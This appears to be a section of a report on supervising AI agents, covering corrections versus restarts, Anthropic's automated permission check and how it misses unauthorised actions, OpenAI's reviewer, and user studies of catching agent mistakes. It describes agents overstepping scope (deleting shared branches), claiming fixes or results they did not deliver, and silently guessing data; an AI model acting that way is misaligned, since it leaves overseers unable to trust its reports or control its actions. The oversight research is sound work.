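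*EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites while a first-person view and the user's request change. Pursuing the wrong target was the largest group of errors for two of the four models whose failures it analysed, and made up 45.7% of those two models' failures in the benchmark's online setting. These errors include continuing to pursue the old target after the request had changed and choosing a target before it was clear. Some agents found the correct replacement but left the old selection in place.

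### Why agents return to the old course

The model receives the earlier conversation again with each request, including the original instruction, the plan based on it and the agent's own explanations. A correction adds a message at the end and removes nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the agent's choice of files and its unfinished code also still reflect its first interpretation of the instruction. If that interpretation was wrong, each new instruction requires the model to repair work built on it.

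Experiments with chat models had similar results before agents were widely used. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models made early assumptions when a request was incomplete and often failed to recover once the missing details arrived. Those models had no tools, whereas an agent can run tests, and a failing test can expose a wrong assumption.

Faulty work can mislead an agent even if the agent never sees the conversation that produced it. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gave coding agents a project containing an earlier agent's incomplete or incorrect changes. The agents always inspected these changes, but in 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. Agents that started from clean code passed most of those tests. One agent looked over the inherited work, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted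 the work after 43 steps without changing any files. The agents that inherited faulty work hadn't been told that anything was wrong, so a specific correction might well have helped.

An agent's reply isn't good evidence that it has dealt with a correction. In one condition of *SecondChance* (2026), a small model, gpt-oss-20b, acknowledged its error in 61% of runs and never fixed it. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, acknowledged its error in 67% of runs and fixed it in 17%. Larger models may do better, but the person who sent the correction should still check the agent's next change.

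### Correcting the agent or starting again

A correction keeps everything the agent has learned, including facts that took a long time to find, but it also keeps the wrong assumption. Pointing to exactly where the error is probably helps, since research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) found that models can often fix an error once they know where it is. Repeating the original request helps less because it gives the agent no new information about what went wrong. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, stopped the agent when it began installing software, and then sent the same request again word for word.

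A fresh session removes the old conversation, and benchmarks give some reason to expect the agent to work better in one. Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes EvoCode-Bench, a coding benchmark in which requirements build up over successive rounds. More than 57% of the failures came in rounds that the models solve easily from a clean state. Even the best performers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed only a little over half of the rounds when they had to build on their own earlier work.

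But restarting an agent can also lower its chance of success. *ContinuityBench* stopped agents partway through a task and had them resume from the same half-finished state with no notes, a summary, or a summary and the full history of actions. Average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. The summary alone did better than the summary with the history in 11 of 18 settings, which weakly suggests that passing on the whole history is seldom worth the trouble. The models were GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may resume more reliably.

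Going back to an earlier checkpoint is often a good compromise. In Claude Code, restoring both the files and the conversation to a point before the mistake removes the mistake but keeps what the agent had learned by then. Restoring only the conversation leaves the faulty code in place, the situation that caused so much trouble in SWE-Residual.

Steering is usually enough to correct a small mistake, such as a misnamed file, and is quicker than starting over. GitHub recommends aborting the turn and starting over when the change of direction is significant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests doing so once further corrections no longer change how the agent interprets the task. In practice, if the agent repeats a mistake after one clear correction, that is probably reason enough to start over.

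A new session works best when one complete request replaces the old request and its corrections. In the first clinic example, the developer could undo the faulty edit and write: "The database stores appointments in London time. Convert them to Greenwich time using the time-zone rules for each date, and test one appointment in June and one in December." This request keeps the fact the first agent discovered and omits its idea of subtracting an hour.

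## Experiments on approving single actions

A permission prompt can prevent a fast, irreversible action like the clinic's deletion only if the person refuses the action. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test that measured how often people refuse and compared them with the automated action check that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

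Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reported how often the check and the testers disagreed. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Testers refused 143 commands in all, so both stopped 137. The check blocked 937 commands, and subtracting the 800 that testers approved also gives 137, so the published counts are consistent.

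| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person and the check had both reviewed every command in this study, and either could stop it, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The person would have had to answer every prompt to add those six catches. Adding the check would have raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6% for someone who already answers every prompt.

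People also refused only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands. Those commands may have looked more ordinary. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, one or two confusing ones could account for most of the difference.

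The check would have stopped far fewer commands if it had only flagged them and left the decision to the person. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it would have flagged, so only 137 would have been stopped. A warning might have made some testers read more carefully, but the study didn't test that.

### Longer sessions

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is *approval fatigue*, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones.

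Since the check did equally well throughout, the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. But Anthropic doesn't say how many testers are behind each percentage or how the vendor chose when to make the swap. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking through faster. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

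### How the automated check decides

In auto mode, Claude Code takes each tool call through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles it, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

1. **The user's own rules.** A narrow rule, such as one that allows a particular test command, takes effect immediately. Claude Code sets aside rules that would allow almost anything, such as any Python script.
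2. **Routine file work.** Claude Code allows reading files and editing those in the project folder, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. **The second model.** This judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the second model works. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%.

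The model judges what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model judges what the script does. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. For example, a user once asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The model would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The default list of blocked actions also includes mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to production databases and sending sensitive data to outsiders.

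To make these judgements, the model normally receives the user's messages, the standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the results of tool calls, which could contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. When Anthropic included both, the check did worse on a set of real overstepping actions.

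When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The person receives a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, and the agent may then retry it. They can also approve it by message, but the message must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't say which branch the agent may overwrite. An approval normally covers one action.

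After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Approving that one prompt returns the session to auto mode, so the person may control only a single decision. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. Claude Code also refuses an action when the check returns no verdict.

### Mistakes the check would allow

Such a check would not have caught every mistake in the clinic's software. The line that subtracted an hour from every reminder came from an edit to a project file, so Claude Code would have allowed it at the second step without consulting the model.

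Later, the agent was about to convert online bookings that were already in Greenwich time. Changes to a production database are on the default block list, but the developer had asked for this migration. If the request named the live database, the check could well have treated it as authorised. The check also doesn't receive tool results, so it wouldn't have had the printed sample in which the support worker spotted an appointment before opening time.

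Deleting the consent forms would normally be on the block list too, but the clinic's settings already allowed the delete command, and narrow rules like that take effect before the check.

A person who knows the clinic could catch all three, but the study doesn't show how often that would happen. Its commands were clearly dangerous, so a tester needed no special knowledge to refuse them.

### How far to trust the comparison

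Anthropic sells Claude Code and reported the study in the announcement that made the check the default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they matched the kinds of action the check blocks by default. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points across more than a thousand people is far too large to be chance, and the choice of commands would have to be very lopsided to explain it.

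The vendor planted each dangerous command by replacing the text of a real prompt, so the command probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for. This may have made it easier for the check to recognise the command as unauthorised. Real agents more often overstep while trying to finish the task. In March, Anthropic tested the check on 52 such actions from its employees' sessions, and it let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

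The testers were not working on their own code, and a bad command in a test environment could not harm them. They might well have read the prompts more carefully if their own files had been at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

Professional developers don't seem to read every prompt closely either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. That figure might include developers who do this only for file searches. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but the result is a reason to doubt that people who are careful with code are equally careful with prompts. Developers who knew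 of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so knowing the risk may not be enough to make people review closely.

Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, which was sensible because anyone who had spotted one would have been on guard for more. But this means we can't tell whether a careful minority would refuse almost every dangerous command or whether everyone would refuse about one in seven, which matters to a team choosing who should watch a shared session. The published study also doesn't report how often a second person watching the same screen would have spoken up.

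### Harmless commands wrongly refused

A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this study, and so would a tester who refused every prompt. A fair judgment of either also requires the rate at which they refuse harmless commands, which the August comparison does not include for the testers or the check. Some of the 143 testers may have refused for reasons unrelated to the danger.

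The best available figure for how often the check wrongly blocks harmless actions is the 0.4% from March. It suggests that the check doesn't block indiscriminately, although it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff. Even a rate this low matters when dangerous actions are rare. If 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are dangerous, a check that catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would stop 89 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones.

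About four in five blocks would then be mistakes. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent can try another way. But if a person had to review every block, they would see mostly harmless actions and soon learn to approve them.

The software developer Simon Willison commented on the study on his blog the day after Anthropic published it. He accepted that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about *prompt injection*, in which text that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would also protect against a command that looks routine but downloads something malicious.

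### An independent experiment with everyday tasks

No outside team appears to have repeated Anthropic's study. The closest independent experiment is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people in the United States from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and personal errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

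One group of participants decided on every action. A second group had a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Arrangement | People | Average prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model decides some, person the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
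| Person sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the group with a model, the model referred all seven out-of-scope actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. This is the arrangement in which a check only flags a command, and it protected people no better than asking about every action. The slightly lower approval rate may be chance. Participants with the model spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds against 8, but they were deciding on a harder mix of actions.

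The experiment also measured wrong refusals, which Anthropic's comparison did not. People who decided on every action blocked about 6% of the necessary ones. With the model, the figure was about 3%, partly because most necessary actions ran without a prompt.

Standing rules protected participants least of the three arrangements. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Before the task, Yan had asked them what the assistant should do in several example cases. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the same action, and participants approved 24 of these prompts. They still reported feeling equally in control under all three arrangements.

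Yan added participants to only the third group after the initial random assignment, but the pattern was the same without them. Participants in that group also saw only the prompts that their own rules triggered, so the experiment can't show why the group approved more.

Yan's participants blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were very different. In Yan's study, the prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and nearly two in five actions were out of scope. Some of those were arguably welcome. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Excluding that call, the 34 blocked 68% of the out-of-scope actions.

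### OpenAI's version of the check

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar check for Codex. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, which limits what it can reach, and a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the boundary. OpenAI reported that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval, and that the reviewing agent approved around 99% of the actions it considered. Neither figure shows what share of dangerous actions the reviewing agent stops, or whether a person would have done better on the same actions.

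The two companies also give their checks different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results as well as the user's messages, and it can look up missing facts. A reviewer like this could have read the clinic's printed sample. But its job is to decide whether the action should cross the boundary, so it might still have missed the early appointment. The agent's explanations could also sway it more easily, which is why Anthropic withholds them from its own check. Testing both designs on the same actions would help show whether the extra information matters more than the added risk of persuasion.

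There is still little independent evidence on how such checks fail. Yan cites AmPermBench, a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode in which the check missed some unauthorised actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous. This is consistent with Anthropic's own finding that most misses came from misreading the user's consent.

### High-stakes changes

Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand dates back to at least March, when it called the check "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully and said it was no substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure. The advice may be sound despite the 13.6% catch rate, because the study measured how people answer prompts in the middle of other work. A developer who sets aside time to inspect one important change may do far better, though no experiment here has tested that.

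Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people can't be left out of these decisions entirely. Their strongest reason is that some of the necessary information, such as an unstated limit on what the agent should touch, exists only in the user's head, and a better model can't supply it. They also found that none of the 21 agent products they examined in April relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That evidence is now out of date, since auto mode does much the same thing by default. The argument about missing information still holds, but an ordinary permission prompt won't necessarily bring that information out. Wang and colleagues themselves complain that repeated prompts turn users into "OK-button machines".

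In Claude Code, a team can write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. The clinic's developers could require a prompt for anything that changes the live database and leave the rest to the check. They would see far fewer prompts, but that alone may not make them careful. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, and Yan's participants did no better with 10 prompts than with 18. Someone approving a database change probably also needs a specific way to check it, such as a trial run on 20 appointments and a colleague who knows when the clinic opens.

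## Experiments on spotting an agent's mistakes

An agent's ordinary mistakes are harder to see than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The line of code that took an hour off every reminder in the clinic's software would look reasonable to most readers, and so would a slightly wrong price in a summary of ticket costs. Researchers have tested whether people spot mistakes like these while an agent works and after it finishes.

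### Supervising an agent while it browses

A *computer-use agent* operates a browser or other software by clicking and typing. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising one, with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and in how closely the person stayed involved. Some were plan-based, which generally means the person and the agent agree on a plan before the agent acts.

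The researchers measured separately how often the agent did something problematic and how often people corrected a problematic action once it was visible. Problematic actions were less common under the plan-based strategies, but people's success in correcting them did not improve to the same degree. Overall, the choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how many problematic actions people faced than on whether they corrected them.

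As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent does something problematic in 40 of 100 runs and its supervisor corrects a quarter of those, leaving 30 bad runs. If a plan cuts the problematic runs to 20 and the supervisor still corrects a quarter, 15 bad runs remain. Without the plan, the supervisor would have to correct 25 of the 40 problematic runs, instead of 10, to get the same result.

A plan may help by giving the agent better instructions, even if no one spots a mistake. In the clinic's first session, an early question about the clock change might have helped in the same way.

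Participants' comments suggested that whether they stepped in depended partly on the controls they had and partly on recognising, while the agent was running, that a moment called for their judgment. Edit access to a shared session lets a colleague step in but doesn't show them when to. In the clinic's migration, the permission prompt did show this, because the agent stopped with 20 converted appointments on the screen.

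Participants rated no strategy best on every measure. The clearest differences were in how much they trusted the agent, and these depended on the context. The study compared four strategies with only 48 people, so it could easily have missed small differences in how well they corrected the agent.

### Watching recordings on manipulative websites

An earlier experiment, from September 2025, used Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI that newer agents have since overtaken. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video websites. Each contained one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. One site had already ticked a box agreeing to share information, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping basket.

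Twenty-two people each did eight tasks on their own and oversaw Operator on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about manipulation. When overseeing, they watched a recording of Operator at work next to its written plan. They could pause the recording, let it continue if they approved of the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed.

Averaged over the 16 sites, people avoided the manipulation about 72% of the time on their own and 85% of the time when they oversaw Operator. Tang and colleagues report an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows a higher rate in only ten. The rate was lower in two tasks and unchanged in the other four, where everyone avoided the manipulation both with and without Operator.

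Much of the improvement probably came from the agent rather than its overseers. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Overseers avoided those 11 about 98% of the time, but they had little to catch. The five on which Operator asked for a decision are a better test of human judgment.

| What the website did | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
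|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected a setting that could harm the user | 33% | 80% |
| Used confusing wording to get consent | 46% | 82% |
| Pressed people to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised important information | 20% | 33% |
| Implied that an account was necessary | 40% | 25% |

On these five, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time on average when working alone and 54% when overseeing the agent. Each rate behind these averages comes from only 10 to 12 people, so one person's choice moves it by eight to ten points. The drop for unnecessary accounts, from four of ten people to three of twelve, could easily be due to chance.

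Overseers did better partly because they were cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, which let them avoid some manipulations they never identified. Ending a task had no downside for them in the experiment, so someone who needs to book a flight by noon may be less willing to stop.

Participants also noticed less when they watched the agent. They reported seeing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Four said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between the plan and the moving screen and often missed actions as a result, and 13 had to guess why the agent made its choices.

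A colleague who follows the agent's screen in a shared session is likely to have the same narrow view. The database administrator in the clinic's migration avoided it by looking up the suspicious appointment in a separate tab.

The trace can sometimes reveal a problem that the agent failed to act on. In one run without a supervisor, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 mentioned a duplicate item in the shopping basket in its reasoning but went on to the checkout anyway. A person reading along could have stopped it there. Operator didn't show its reasons by default, so a person watching it would have had to spot the duplicate on the page.

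The participants watched recordings, so the experiment can't show whether they would have intervened quickly enough in a live run or whether the agent would have followed a correction.

### Small errors in long traces

People often leave an agent to work and judge the result later. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this practice using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool in which an agent uses a web browser. The agent's trace contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions before they happen.

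In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each ran three tasks at the same time. They could step in whenever they liked, and they also judged the final results. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, 16 of 31 ended with a wrong result:

- **Adding a pizza to an online order:** 1 of 9 was wrong. The agent's log claimed that it had added three items. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.
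- **Listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site:** 5 of 10 were wrong, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the relevant part of the page.
- **Comparing annual passes with day tickets at the Seattle Aquarium:** 10 of 12 were wrong. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made an estimate.

The agent estimated the child's price in six of the aquarium attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents have their own prices. Only two people noticed this. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, and the agent didn't manage to provide them for both.

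Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed unlikely. This catches an absurd total, but an estimated ticket price usually looks plausible. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the error rate was due to the display. The researchers also designed the tasks to be difficult and to cause mistakes some of the time.

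### Three other ways to show a run

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand, each with links to marked-up screenshots:

- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short written explanation of the answer, in which names and actions link to the supporting screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, followed by a list of assumptions the agent made. For the aquarium, one requirement might be that the total covers four visits, and one assumption that the family lives out of state.

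Twelve employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished runs. Each person saw three runs with each display, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged accurately | Right answers judged accurately | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
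| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best and took longest. However, each display had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Each figure for wrong answers is based on 23 judgments, and the flowchart and the specification differ by six.

The participants' explanations are probably more useful than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or close to what they would have done. A display that shows only the main steps makes this mistake easy, since an agent can follow a sensible plan and carry out one step badly. A flowchart of the clinic's first session would have looked tidy and wouldn't have shown that the winter date was missing.

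Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. In the clinic's migration, a line stating that the script treats every appointment as London time would have given the support worker and the database administrator something specific to question. But the researchers wrote the lists themselves from the trace. A tool would have to generate them, and it may leave out the assumption that causes the trouble.

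### A faster display that found no more errors

The third study tested a new interface built around the specification. The interface linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the full trace, highlighted the relevant text and screenshots, and linked to the websites. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the new interface and four with the standard one. In each set of four, two answers were wrong because of real mistakes by an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes for each run and could use the web freely.

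The researchers summarised the differences with *Hedges' g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in terms of how much individual results vary. This puts seconds, percentages and ratings on the same scale. The calculation divides the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average, and then makes a small reduction because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect:

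g = J × (average with new display − average with standard display) / standard deviation

J is the correction for small samples and is slightly below 1. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 seconds with the standard one. The standard deviation across both displays was about 61.7 seconds and J was about 0.97, so

g = 0.97 × (−41.2 / 61.7) ≈ −0.65

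The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Standard display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
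| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval gives a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The calculations for both treat each answer as though it came from a different person, but the same 12 people gave all the answers, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

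The published averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of those with the standard display and none with the new one.

Participants missed 11 wrong answers both with and without the new display, but were more confident with it. The researchers suggest that the green ticks on its checklist might have contributed to this confidence. They ticked a requirement even when the trace wrongly recorded it as complete, because a tool that relied on the trace would do the same. Readers may treat the checklist as a second opinion when it only repeats the agent's own account.

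Participants often checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Many also looked up the answer in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

### Silent defects and visible failures in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on checking finished work. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to write six short functions with the help of a coding agent. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before moving on, they had to get a supplied set of tests to pass. The instructions warned them that these tests covered only basic functionality.

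The researchers controlled what the agent produced. The six tasks came in two rounds of three, and each round contained one task of each type:

- **No defect:** the code was correct and passed the tests.
- **Silent defect:** the code broke one of the less obvious requirements or failed on an unusual input, but still passed the tests.
- **Visible failure:** the code was wrong, the tests failed, and a comment explained the problem.

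Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The resolution rate for visible failures isn't comparable, because participants couldn't move on until the tests passed. Visible failures were useful for seeing whether an obvious mistake made people check the next task more carefully.

Participants may have improved in the second round partly because they had been warned. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, so many learned that they had submitted faulty code. One said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People seldom get such a warning in ordinary reviewing, so the 28% from the first round is probably a better guide to it. Success also depended on the defect, ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of six tasks might have produced quite different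 totals.

### Where the checking broke down

Few people handed in their code without any checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did something beyond running the supplied tests. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something related to the task's requirements | 40 |
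| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check, which brings the total to 28.

The largest loss came from untargeted checks. In 23 tasks, people used checks such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the function had to total a member's charges, including approved, refunded and cancelled ones. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would pass. A test with one approved charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the total should be zero.

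The agent's June test in the clinic's first session had the same weakness, and the developer would have learned nothing from a hundred runs.

In five tasks, participants saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. The same can happen in a live session, where a colleague may run the right query but overlook an unusual line in the result.

Participants did extra checking in about 91% of tasks in both rounds. But in the second round they aimed their checks at the requirements in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, and recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. After allowing for the difficulty of individual tasks, the researchers found clear evidence of a change in recognising and fixing defects, but not in aiming checks at the requirements.

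### Confidence, time and skill

Confidence was a poor guide to whether someone had missed a defect. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that their code met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 silent-defect tasks that they got wrong and rated. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when people had dealt with the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Learning about their first-round results barely changed their average confidence on silent-defect tasks, which went from 4.17 to 4.09.

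Participants judged their own effort somewhat better. They rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten gave the higher rating to the one they caught. But someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who generally gave low ones. A team deciding how far to rely on a review might therefore ask whether the reviewer looked more closely than usual and what they tried, which is much more useful than asking how sure they are.

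Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Careful reading probably explains some of the gap, but people who found the defect also had to fix the code and test it again, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. People who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time without typing, 62% compared with 43%, so a colleague who goes quiet during a shared session may be reading closely. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably indicated whether someone would catch the defect.

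Skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own ability, but the direction is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is weak evidence for choosing a reviewer who knows the subject over one who uses agents a lot. Less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident, so a team can't count on them to ask for help.

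### Whether an obvious failure makes people more careful

Overall, having just seen a visible failure didn't help people catch silent defects. They caught 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the task order and 40% of those that came after. The comparison is slightly weakened because everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

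Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after the failure, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A plausible explanation is that the failure put people on their guard and a single success was enough to reassure them.

The evidence for this is thin. Only six people contributed to the 1 in 11, and the order of tasks was the same for each person in both rounds. A statistical test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.046, meaning a gap this large would turn up about once in 22 tries if timing made no difference. The published figures are also off by one catch. A rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 catches in 35 tasks, but the catches reported for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing catch belonged to the smaller group, its rate would double to 2 in 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive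 rather than conclusive.

### How much applies to a shared session

The four sets of experiments differ in what people had to find and when they looked.

| Experiment | People | What could go wrong | When people looked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 48 | Problematic actions by a web agent | During the run | Plans meant fewer problems, with weaker gains in correcting them |
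| Tang and colleagues | 22 | One manipulative design on each website | During a recording | Avoided 85%, against 72% when working alone |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | Real wrong answers from an agent | After the run | Found 13 of 24 with either display |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | Defects planted in short functions | After the agent wrote each function | Resolved 28 of 71 silent defects |

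The percentages measure different outcomes, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods. Avoiding a manipulative page can be as simple as giving up. To reject a wrong answer, a person has to notice that something is wrong, and to resolve a silent defect, they also have to find the cause and fix it.

Mistakes were far more common in these experiments than most reviewers would expect from a good agent. All of Tang's websites contained a manipulation, half the answers in the third Microsoft study were wrong, and four of the six functions in the Python experiment initially contained a defect. People who keep meeting mistakes probably look harder for them, so catch rates in daily work could be lower. They could also be higher, because the participants had little to lose. One participant in the Python experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if it mattered.

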